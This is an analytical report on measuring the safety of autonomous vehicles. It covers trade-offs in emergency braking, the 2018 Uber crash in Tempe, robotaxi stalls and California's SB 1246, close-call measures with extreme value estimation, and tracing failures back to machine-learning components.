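| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for real emergencies | 99 | 95 |
| Real emergencies missed | 1 | 5 |
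| False stops | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total emergency stops | 1,099 | 195 |

If the developer switches from the sensitive to the strict setting, emergency stops fall by 82% and passengers have a smoother ride, but missed emergencies rise from one to five. The fleet's record still appears to improve, because a missed stop produces no deceleration to record and so isn't counted.

Which setting is safer depends on how much harm each type of error causes. If one in 1,000 false stops causes a rear-end crash, the strict setting prevents about 0.9 rear-end crashes. If the vehicle hits someone in half of the missed emergencies, the strict setting also adds two collisions. The sensitive setting is clearly better under these assumptions, but it might not be on a freeway where many lorries follow too closely.

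More generally, let *p* be the probability that the obstacle is real, *M* the harm from failing to brake for a real one, and *F* the harm from braking when there is none. Braking is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is 200 times *F*, the vehicle should brake whenever *p* is above about 0.5%. If a lorry is close behind and *M* is only 10 times *F*, the threshold rises to about 9%. The best threshold therefore depends on the traffic behind, which the vehicle can measure. Estimating *p* is harder because confidence scores are unreliable.

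Developers can also reduce both errors at once with better detection, a second independent sensor, or gentle braking while the system gathers more evidence. Waiting without braking also reduces false stops, but a car at 43 mph travels 19 metres each second.

### The death in Tempe

Uber chose to have its self-driving software wait before braking hard. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test vehicles, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software had detected, and the table is based on its final report.

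| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
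| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0 | 39 | | Impact |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

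When the software finally detected the danger, a rule that Uber called "action suppression" took effect. It applied whenever avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. The system then held back its braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real, or until the human operator took over. If the hazard remained after that second and the permitted braking could still prevent the collision, the system braked. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent it, the system sounded an alert and slowed gradually, instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. Uber told the investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

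The operator was supposed to be the safeguard, but the system gave her no alert when the suppression began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

The one-second suppression of braking deserves only part of the blame. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, but within its limit on how fast braking could build up, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. Without that limit, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, which is far more survivable. If the software had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before the impact, steady braking at a little over 4 m/s² could have stopped the car in time. That is firm braking, but below California's present threshold for a hard-braking report.

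The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but concluded that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of the tests. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, because its radar might interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

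A count of emergency stops would have given no warning. Uber's suppression rule kept both false and necessary stops out of the record, so the count would have been low by design. Even the fatal trip would not have included a hard-braking event under California's 2026 definition, because the car was only slowing gently for a planned right turn before the impact.

The crash record gave little warning either. From September 2016 to March 2018, Uber's vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber, 25 times from behind. None involved hitting a pedestrian, and the fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. A reviewer might reasonably have worried more about unexpected braking than about missed pedestrians.

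Uber could have monitored better precursors. Vehicle operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing outside a crosswalk. For each encounter, Uber could have checked whether the software classified the person consistently and predicted their path. It could also have counted how often the suppression began and reviewed what was in front of the car each time. A company that filters its vehicles' emergency braking should log the potential stops that the system evaluated as well as those it made.

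Uber removed the suppression in stages after the crash and let the system brake to lessen an unavoidable impact. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The last two changes address the causes of the late response, so they could reduce missed hazards without necessarily adding false stops.

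### When the needless stop is the hazard

Lee described the harm from unnecessary braking as discomfort. NHTSA investigated it as a possible safety defect, with different results for Tesla and Cruise.

The Tesla case ended in 2026 without a recall, after about 25,900 reported incidents and no crashes. If those reports were a fair sample, the rule of three would put the risk below about one crash per 8,600 incidents. That risk is low for an individual driver, but even at one crash per 10,000 false stops, a large fleet with 1,000 false stops a week would have a crash about every ten weeks. Tesla drivers could also cut the braking short by pressing the accelerator, which passengers in a driverless taxi cannot do.

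NHTSA opened its Cruise investigation in December 2022, after three crashes in which a Cruise vehicle braked hard and another road user hit it from behind. It closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise agreed to recall almost 1,200 vehicles. Thousands of complaints about unexpected braking in Teslas, by contrast, did not lead to a recall. This difference seems defensible because the Cruise crashes were evidence that such braking could cause harm, whereas the number of complaints indicated how often it happened in Teslas.

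The driver behind is usually at fault in law for a rear-end crash, so a monitoring programme that counted only crashes blamed on the robotaxi would miss most of the harm from false stops. Waymo's record suggests that rear-end crashes are harder to prevent than other types. Its front-to-rear injury crashes are about half the number expected of human drivers over the same distance, while its injury crashes at intersections are more than 90% below the expected number. Needless braking may be part of the reason, but the crash totals don't separate crashes caused by it from those in which a car waiting properly at a red light is hit from behind.

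### Harm from standing still

A fallback stop is meant to end the danger and often does, but the outcome depends on where the vehicle stops and how it gets there.

Pulling over after a collision can be more dangerous than staying stopped, as it was in Cruise's most serious accident. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. Because its software misclassified the collision, the vehicle then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Staying in the lane would have blocked traffic but been much safer for her.

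More often, the problem is that the vehicle stays stopped. In August 2023, according to the San Francisco Fire Department, two stopped Cruise vehicles delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise disputed this, saying the ambulance had room to pass and left as soon as the patient was on board. It is very hard to establish how much a delay of a minute or two contributed to a death. The event does not appear in crash statistics because the stopped vehicles hit nobody.

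Cities still complain about such events. Conklin (2026) wrote in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, an article for the association of Californian cities, that more cities were dealing with driverless vehicles that stall, obstruct traffic or interfere with emergency operations. The association was lobbying for a new law at the time, so its account is not neutral, and it gave no rate for these events.

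The harm from stalls depends on their duration and location as well as their number, so a rate of stalls per mile would not measure it well. If one fleet has 100 stalls of three minutes each and another has 10 stalls of an hour each over the same distance, the first has ten times as many stalls but blocks lanes for half as long. On a street where an emergency vehicle passes every 12 hours on average, a 30-minute stall has about a 4% chance of being in the way of one. A hundred such stalls would obstruct about four emergency vehicles, though many of these could drive around the stalled vehicle.

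This estimate assumes that stalls and emergencies are independent. That assumption fails when stalls matter most, because a power cut like San Francisco's in December 2025, a flood or an earthquake can stall many robotaxis at once and also require fire engines to respond. California asks about other stalled vehicles within 50 metres, and the answers will reveal clusters on one street but not 40 vehicles spread across a city.

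### A wider definition of risk

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and in road safety that harm is mostly injury in a crash. Philip Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that this definition is too narrow for vehicles without drivers. They would count a wider range of losses, including harm to society, and consider patterns of losses as well as single events. They would also require a safe vehicle to respect legal and ethical limits, even if its overall injury record is good.

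On this view, a fleet that rarely crashes but regularly blocks fire stations has a safety problem. Its low crash rate doesn't cancel out the harm, partly because the safe rides benefit passengers, while the person waiting for an ambulance may never have used a robotaxi.

The definition could turn every inconvenience into a safety issue, which is mainly a reason to weight events by severity. Delivery vans block lanes every day, and few people call them unsafe. A regulator that gave a blocked bus the same weight as a near miss with a child would distract engineers from the worse hazard. California's immobilization form already goes some way towards such weighting by separating blocked ambulances from blocked commuters.

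California's rules also adopt part of the wider view by defining a safety case as one in which the company must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury "or exacerbating injury". The last phrase seems to cover a patient whose condition worsens because a stopped vehicle delays treatment, even though the vehicle did not cause the original injury.

### SB 1246 and the 30-minute limit

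Under the rules adopted in April 2026, emergency officials can send a driverless vehicle company an electronic message marking out an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The message is of little use for a vehicle that can't move. California DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its vehicles violate such an order.

Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, deals with that case. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by San Francisco's county transportation authority, the law takes effect in July 2028. Companies will then have to send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one, enable officials to shut down or move vehicles, and tell cities and counties about outages that affect their fleets. They must also track their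 response times and report them to the state every quarter. A company faces a fine of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an ambulance, fire engine or police car for more than 30 minutes after officials have asked for a technician. Other violations carry fines of up to $5,000.

A person in cardiac arrest needs help within minutes, so a stalled vehicle could do its worst harm long before the higher fine applies at thirty minutes. The thirty minutes also start only when officials make the request, after somebody on the scene has noticed the vehicle, decided that it won't move and made contact. The DMV's immobilization report counts time from when the vehicle stops, which is a better measure of the obstruction.

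According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to clear an obstructing vehicle within 5 minutes of detecting the obstruction if the vehicle could still drive, and within 30 minutes if it needed a tow or a crew. SFCTA's summary of the signed law mentions only the 30-minute limit.

In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), a comment on the bill's April version, the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation objected to "rigid, prescriptive rules" in place of performance-based standards. This is a fair criticism of the duty to send a technician, since a company that could free every vehicle remotely within a minute might have little need for one. It is less convincing against a time limit, which specifies a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it.

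For monitoring, the quarterly response times may be more useful than the fines. If a company's typical response lengthened from 12 minutes to 25, the state could see the change before any vehicle exceeded the 30-minute limit, but only if the reports included the individual times or their distribution. A list of violations would include only the responses that exceeded the limit.

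## Close calls and the estimation of crash risk

A vehicle can record its own hard stops and stalls without measuring the traffic around it, but counting close calls requires a measure of how near it came to colliding with someone or something else. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2008) defines a traffic conflict as a situation in which two vehicles are on a collision course and one must take evasive action. Most measures of closeness quantify one part of that definition.

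### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

Two of the most common measures, both defined in *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025), are times. Time to collision (TTC) is the time left until two road users collide if neither changes its movement. For one vehicle behind another in the same lane,

TTC = *d*/(*v*₁ − *v*₂),

where *d* is the gap between them, *v*₁ the speed of the vehicle behind and *v*₂ the speed of the one in front. If a robotaxi travelling at 18 m/s (40 mph) is 20 metres behind a car that has slowed to 8 m/s, the gap is closing at 10 m/s and the TTC is 2 seconds. The value changes from moment to moment, so analysts usually keep the lowest one from each encounter.

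Post-encroachment time (PET) is for paths that cross. It is the time between the first road user leaving the shared area, at *t*₁, and the second entering it, at *t*₂:

PET = *t*₂ − *t*₁.

If a cyclist clears a robotaxi's path 12.0 seconds into a recording and the robotaxi reaches the crossing point at 12.8 seconds, the PET is 0.8 seconds. At a steady 13 m/s (about 30 mph), the robotaxi was about 10 metres away when the cyclist cleared its path.

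Time to collision (TTC) is finite only when two road users are on a collision course. A robotaxi that overtakes a cyclist with 20 cm to spare may never have been on one, so its TTC is infinite throughout, although a small wobble could have killed the cyclist. A car 5 metres behind another at 65 mph also has an infinite TTC as long as their speeds match. Post-encroachment time (PET) does detect the tailgating, because for vehicles in the same lane it equals the time gap between them, here 0.17 seconds. It misses the close pass because the cyclist's path runs alongside the robotaxi's without crossing it. It also misses many emergency stops. If a robotaxi stops one metre short of a pedestrian and lets them finish crossing, it enters the shared area several seconds after they have left, so the high PET wrongly suggests a safe encounter.

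Neither measure accounts for how much harm a crash would be likely to cause. With a TTC of one second, a crash at walking pace might dent a bumper, while one at a closing speed of 20 m/s could kill someone.

An alternative is to divide the braking a vehicle needs to avoid a collision by the maximum braking it can achieve. Åsljung (2022) calls this ratio the brake threat number in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology. The robotaxi 20 metres behind the slower car needs to brake at 2.5 m/s². If it can brake at up to 8 m/s², the ratio is about 0.3. At a ratio of 1, braking can only just prevent the collision.

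### Extending the tail to a crash

A count of close calls does not by itself give a crash rate. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a critique of current crash prediction, points out that many encounters with a time-to-collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds end safely and that researchers disagree about which threshold indicates danger. Multiplying the count by a fixed ratio of crashes to close calls would repeat the mistake of Heinrich's triangle.

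Extreme value theory uses more of the data. Analysts measure how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer, then extend that pattern to the point of collision. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate floods higher than any on record. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) reports that Songchitruksa and Tarko applied the theory to right-angle crashes at urban junctions in 2006, using post-encroachment time (PET) and no accident records.

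Let *x* be minus the lowest TTC in an encounter, so that a TTC of 1.2 seconds gives *x* = −1.2, and *x* = 0 is a crash. The analyst chooses a threshold *u* and keeps only the encounters above it. If *u* is high enough, the amounts by which these encounters exceed it approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding *u* by more than *y* is

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

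The scale σ sets how far a typical encounter goes past the threshold, and the shape ξ sets how the tail thins. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ), so each further step towards a crash removes the same fraction of the remaining encounters. When ξ is negative, the fraction removed grows with each step until none remain.

A hypothetical fleet has 200 encounters with a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds in 100,000 miles. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the negated TTCs has a scale of 0.25. The threshold is −1.5 and a crash occurs at 0, so a crash exceeds the threshold by 1.5. If the shape is 0, the chance that one of these encounters is a crash is e^(−6), or about 0.0025, which gives 0.50 expected crashes. If the shape is −0.1, the chance is (1 − 0.6)^10, or about 0.0001, which gives 0.02 expected crashes.

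| TTC below | Expected encounters, shape 0 | Expected encounters, shape −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 200 | 200 |
| 1.25 s | 74 | 70 |
| 1.0 s | 27 | 21 |
| 0.75 s | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 s | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 s | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 (crash) | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The estimates differ 24-fold, from one crash per 200,000 miles to one per 4.8 million. But the two columns are nearly the same down to one second, where most of the data are. With 200 encounters, the standard error of the fitted shape is about 0.07, so the analyst can't reliably tell a shape of 0 from one of −0.1. A shape of +0.1 would give 1.8 crashes, and any shape below about −0.17 would give none, because the tail would end before it reached a collision.

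More driving makes the crash estimate more precise, up to a point. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have 1,600 encounters in less than two days, enough to shrink the margin of error on the shape parameter to about ±0.05. For a shape of 0, give or take that margin, the estimate would still range from 0.16 to 1.05 crashes per 100,000 miles, even if the scale parameter were known exactly.

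The threshold also affects the estimate, because ordinary driving determines the fitted tail if the threshold is too far from a crash, and few encounters are left to fit if it is too close. However much data is collected, the estimate still depends on the assumption that the pattern continues smoothly beyond the closest encounter on record. *Simulating the Unseen* calls this assumption strong and hard to verify.

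### Checking the estimates against real crashes

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared extreme value estimates with police records for five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times, using a learned model of human driving. Because vehicles turn and cross at junctions, they used a two-dimensional time-to-collision (TTC), which treats each vehicle as a rectangle and measures the distance between the two along their direction of relative motion.

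The junctions had between 0.33 and 2.67 recorded crashes a year. When Liu and colleagues fitted a tail distribution to each simulated hour and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% ranges for the recorded rates. The test was lenient, since the range for a junction with one crash a year ran from 0.21 to 2.92. When they pooled the five hours before fitting, only three predictions fell within the ranges. At one junction, pooling the same simulated traffic lowered the prediction from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. Their printed formula also scales up the chance of a crash per close call by the hours in a year, without multiplying by the number of close calls. If they used that formula to calculate the predictions, some of the agreement with the recorded rates is coincidental.

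The simulated vehicles also sometimes collided with each other. Counting those collisions directly would have predicted 47,304 crashes a year at the junction, which actually had 2.67. A simulation can therefore produce realistic close calls but unrealistic crashes, probably because its training data contain hardly any crashes.

A test with real vehicles gave somewhat better support. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, fitted the model to 250,000 km of human driving and found its estimate reasonable compared with rear-end collision statistics. But the estimate depended on how closeness was measured. In Åsljung's comparisons, measures of how near a vehicle was to being unable to avoid a crash, such as the brake threat number, worked better than time to collision.

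The answer also depended on how the researchers fitted the tail. A fit to only the few most extreme events made the drivers look much safer than average, which Åsljung attributes to their being trained test drivers. That may be right, but if two ways of fitting the same data lead to different conclusions, researchers need grounds beyond the data to choose between them.

### Hard braking on the same roads

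Hard braking is a cruder sign of a close call, but it can be measured on far more roads because it requires no information about other vehicles. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, matched braking data from Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes. Their data covered about 100,000 road segments and 1.3 million crashes in California, and about 65,000 segments and 430,000 crashes in Virginia. They counted any deceleration above 3 m/s² as hard braking, a threshold well below the 5 m/s² in California's reporting rule.

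Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, after adjustment for road type, number of lanes and presence of ramps. The relationship, which Li and colleagues call "strong and direct", was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with twice the hard-braking rate has about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. With 100,000 segments, even a very weak association is statistically significant.

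The study's main example is a merge between two California freeways, which has about 70 times the average rate of hard braking for the state's freeways and a crash roughly every six weeks. Under the model's California coefficient, 70 times the braking is associated with only 9% more crashes. In the same model, the presence of a ramp multiplies the crash rate by about 3.5. Hard braking does identify this merge as dangerous, but the road layout probably explains more of the danger.

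Smaller studies have found closer links for particular kinds of crash. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) compared hard braking at eight junctions with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes and found a strong correlation, especially for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line.

These results help a highway agency decide which junction to rebuild. They are much less useful to a robotaxi operator, who wants to know whether new software drives worse than the old software on the same streets. The braking data in Li and colleagues' study are also more recent than most of the crashes, so they can't show that braking increases before crashes do, as it must to be a leading indicator. In Google's own summary of the work, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li (2026) draw no conclusions about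 driving behaviour separately from location.

### Close calls by the same drivers

Evidence about drivers comes from naturalistic studies, in which researchers put cameras and sensors in people's cars and record their usual driving. The first large one in the United States, the 100-Car study, recorded 102 drivers in the Washington area for a year, over about 2 million miles, according to *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios*.

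In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) analysed 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy, however slight. A near-crash was an event that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes. This association holds between drivers, not just between roads, but both counts come from the same year, so it does not show whether near-crashes predict later crashes.

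Guo and colleagues also found that, in conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the driver reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of the 14 crashes. They treat the missing reaction as what turns a near-crash into a crash, and saw no evidence that the causes differed otherwise. But a driver looking at a phone may have few near-crashes of this kind, because avoiding the crash at the last second requires looking up in time. A later reanalysis of the same study, *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, used extreme value methods and found a severe discrepancy for near-crashes in which the car almost struck the vehicle in front.

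*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) revisited the question using 2,000 near-crashes from a larger successor study. Reviewers rated the severity of each one and compared them with crashes and normal driving. Near-crashes of moderate and high severity proved useful stand-ins for crashes, but it is still unclear whether they can stand in for the most extreme crashes, for which an operator most needs a substitute.

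### Do human relations hold for automated vehicles?

All of these relations come from human driving, real or simulated, and an automated vehicle may be safe at distances that would be dangerous for a person. Suppose a vehicle is 15 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, which gives a TTC of 1.5 seconds. A human who takes one second to react has 5 metres left when braking starts and needs to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can do. An automated system that reacts in 0.2 seconds has 13 metres left and needs less than 4 m/s². Counting these as equivalent close calls would overstate the automated vehicle's risk. A brake threat number that allows for each driver's reaction time would correct this.

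The vehicle behind an autonomous vehicle usually still has a human driver. Most crashes of automated test vehicles in California between September 2014 and March 2017 were rear-end collisions in which another driver hit the test vehicle, usually when it was barely moving, according to research that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews. An operator therefore has to measure how fast traffic is approaching its vehicles from behind, and how closely they approach others.

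Automation may also violate the smoothness assumption of extreme value theory. If an emergency braking function takes over whenever the time to collision falls below one second, encounters above that threshold reflect the planning software and those below it reflect the emergency function. Analysts who fit the tail mostly to encounters above the threshold learn little about how often the emergency function fails.

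A more serious problem is that some failures cause crashes without producing close calls first. Suppose the invented fleet has the thin tail, which predicts 0.02 crashes per 100,000 miles, but once in 500,000 miles its detector completely misses a pedestrian and the vehicle hits them. That adds 0.2 crashes per 100,000 miles, ten times the predicted number, and the 200 close calls may include no sign of this failure. In the Tempe crash, a TTC calculated from the predictions of Uber's software would have shown no conflict until 1.5 seconds before impact.

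A vehicle that can't see a pedestrian will not always hit them. Sometimes it will pass just in front of or behind them, and those misses are close calls too. The geometry gives a rough estimate of how many to expect. A person walking at 1.4 m/s takes about 1.8 seconds to cross the path of a car 2 metres wide, and a car at 30 mph takes about 0.4 seconds to pass the crossing point. If neither reacts and the timing is random, they collide when their arrival times fall within a window of about 2.2 seconds. Counting misses with a post-encroachment time (the gap between one leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it) below 1.5 seconds as close calls adds 1.5 seconds on each side of that window, or 3 seconds in total. This gives about 1.4 close calls per collision, compared with 11 near-crashes per crash in the 100-Car study.

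Pedestrians who jump clear would raise the number, so the operator would probably get some warning, but much less than the human ratio suggests. The operator would also have to reprocess the raw sensor data to find these misses.

A better reply is that the operator of a large fleet can fit the tail to its own vehicles' encounters and compare the predictions with its own crashes, so it doesn't need to borrow a relation from human drivers. At Waymo's average rate, 4 million miles a week produce about 35 injury crashes in a quarter. A model that predicted 12 would be clearly wrong by the end of that quarter, and one that was 24 times too low would look wrong within a couple of weeks. This answer seems convincing to me for common crashes, but it is weak for rare ones, because the same driving produces only one or two crashes that injure a pedestrian.

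To judge a new release, the operator may not need the absolute crash rate. If close calls double and the shape and scale of the tail stay the same, expected crashes also double, whichever shape is correct. But the number of close calls alone is not enough. If it stayed at 200 while the scale rose from 0.25 to 0.30, expected crashes would rise by a factor of 2.7 if the shape were 0, and by a factor of more than 9 if it were −0.1.

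Åsljung tested a monitor of this kind on a simulated fleet and found that it stopped unsafe software much sooner than a monitor that waited for actual failures, but at the risk of false alarms. One version of the brake threat number assumed that other vehicles would keep accelerating or braking at a constant rate. It produced four times as many failures as a version that Åsljung calculated afterwards from what the vehicles had done. The second version reduced risk by a similar amount, so an operator that can wait until an encounter is over loses little by using it.

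## From event rates to failures of machine-learning components

If close calls double after a software release, the operator knows that the fleet has become more dangerous but not what to repair. The detector may be missing pedestrians, the prediction software may be predicting their paths incorrectly, or the planner may be leaving them too little room. The software may also be fine, and the fleet may have moved to busier streets. Engineers have to trace individual events back to the output of each component to distinguish these causes.

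### Tracing one event

Suppose a robotaxi passes a cyclist with 30 cm to spare. Engineers can look for the cause in four steps.

1. They replay the log and line up every component's output by time, so they can see what the detector, the prediction software and the planner each produced at any instant.
2. They establish what was really there. A reviewer, or a larger model that can also use images from after the event, marks the cyclist's true position in the raw sensor data.
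3. They compare each output with this record and look for the first one that was wrong. Here the detector placed the cyclist correctly, but the software predicted that the cyclist would ride straight on, and the cyclist swung out around a pothole.
4. They replace the wrong prediction with the path the cyclist took and run the planner again. If the new plan leaves a safe gap, the prediction error was a cause of the close call. If the vehicle still passes too close, the planner would have failed anyway.

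The fourth step is necessary because components are slightly wrong almost all the time. If a detector places most parked cars 10 cm from their true position, the first wrong output before any event will nearly always be a harmless detection error. The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reports perception errors that made driving software fail in simulation, even though they looked benign by the usual measures of perception. Because the researchers deliberately searched for such errors, their result shows that they exist but not how common they are on the road.

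Researchers have automated much of this work. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes software that turns a raw recording into a synchronised record of all the modules' outputs and marks the interval in which the vehicle went wrong. It then generates hypotheses about the faulty module and checks each one against the record. *MoDitector* (2025) tested the correction step by rerunning simulated failures with one module's output replaced by the correct output. This prevented 89.2% of the failures attributed to perception and 89.3% of those attributed to prediction. The figure for planning and control was 100%, but this means little because the replacement there was immediate braking, which would prevent many collisions whatever their cause.

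*ACAV* (2024) tested its attribution tool on accident recordings with planted faults. The tool made no false attributions and found 96% of the prediction faults and 83% of the planning faults. Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones, though, and the tool may not work when another vehicle hits the automated one from behind. This is a serious gap, since such crashes are common in Waymo's record. The method in *ROCAS* (2024) also looks for a setting, such as a braking threshold, that could have been changed to prevent the accident. For two types of accident, it attributed the accident to perception but found no such setting. A learned detector's mistakes often come from its training, so there may be no setting to correct.

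End-to-end networks make attribution even harder because they may have no separate modules to compare. In *CorrectAD* (2025), a model receives video from six directions and the planned path, then classifies the cause of the collision as something in the foreground, the background or the weather. An answer such as "rain" describes the conditions in which the network failed, which helps a developer choose new training data. That rain caused the collision is only a hypothesis until someone removes it in simulation and the car no longer crashes.

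Some events also have more than one cause. If the detector reports a stopped car half a second late and the planner has left too short a following distance, correcting either error might prevent the crash. The percentage of failures attributed to perception therefore depends on the rule for assigning such cases.

### The 2018 study of California's reports

Outsiders have rarely had the logs needed for this kind of tracing. For years, their best substitute was the reports that companies filed with the California DMV. In 2018, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues used these reports in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* to estimate how often machine learning was responsible for disengagements. Their data ran from September 2014 to November 2016 and covered 144 vehicles, 1,116,605 miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents.

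The reports were scanned documents in different formats, so the researchers converted them to text. They then built a dictionary of phrases that indicated particular faults and gave each disengagement the fault tag that shared the most keywords with its description. For example, they tagged "software module froze" as an ordinary software fault and "didn't see the lead vehicle" as a recognition system fault. They then grouped the tags into machine learning and computing systems. They attributed 64% of disengagements to machine learning (about 44% to perception and 20% to planning and control) and about 34% to hardware and ordinary software.

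The descriptions are the weakest part of this evidence. One Waymo entry consists of the month, the type of road and the phrase "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user". The researchers tagged it as environmental, a category they counted as a failure of machine-learning perception. But the car may have detected the road user correctly, and the test driver may have taken over just to be safe. In another case, a Waymo prototype decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop, the test driver took over, and a car behind hit the prototype. Banerjee and colleagues note that the log gives the cause as either a reckless road user or "incorrect behavior prediction". Their scheme assigns the first cause to perception and the second to a different part of the software.

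The 64% also seems to describe a minority of the disengagements. The study breaks down causes for only five manufacturers, and the researchers set Tesla aside because they could not classify 98% of its reports. The other four, Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo, had 1,431 disengagements, or 27% of the total. Weighting each manufacturer's percentage by its number of disengagements reproduces the 64%. The breakdown omits Bosch, which reported 2,067 disengagements, and Mercedes-Benz, which reported 1,360.

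Even among those four companies, the share of disengagements attributed to machine learning depended on what each company filed. It was 88% for Delphi and 3% for Volkswagen. All of Volkswagen's disengagements began automatically and had entries such as "watchdog error". Such alarms rarely reveal errors in learned components.

Jha, one of the researchers, later warned in a doctoral thesis, *Assessing Dependability of Emergent Large-Scale Autonomous Systems in the Wild* (2021), that field-failure data are noisy and incomplete and force analysts to make possibly untrue assumptions about a system.

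Later studies also relied on company reports. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used an algorithm to group the 2023 descriptions by wording and labelled each group by hand, but the result still depends on what companies chose to write. Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, sorted the 2021 reports by cause and by who had ended automated driving.

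| Cause | Disengagements | Begun by the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1,229 | 7% |
| Decision and control | 1,048 | 10% |
| Vehicle platform | 352 | 70% |

The last column is the most useful because it shows who detected each kind of error. Vehicles usually detected trouble with their own hardware and basic software, but drivers had to catch more than 90% of the errors in perceiving the road and deciding what to do. Richter and colleagues also converted the counts into failure rates per hour, assuming that disengagements track failures. That assumption is hard to accept because companies differed so much in what they reported. The studies support the view that learned components caused many, and probably most, of the errors that drivers corrected, but they can't support a figure as exact as 64%.

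### When the total hides the change

An operator with its own logs can learn much more by having people review a sample of events. Suppose a new release raises emergency stops from 500 to 650 per 100,000 miles. Reviewers would take random samples of stops from before and after the release and judge whether each stop had a real reason.

| Per 100,000 miles | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
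| All emergency stops | 500 | 650 |
| Share of sampled stops that were false | 30% | 46% |
| False stops | 150 | 299 |
| Justified stops | 350 | 351 |

The total rose by only 30%, but false stops doubled while justified stops held steady. If the fleet had moved to busier streets, justified stops would probably have risen too, which suggests that the software changed, rather than the surroundings. A careful reviewer would also count late stops separately, because they have a real reason and would otherwise be counted as justified.

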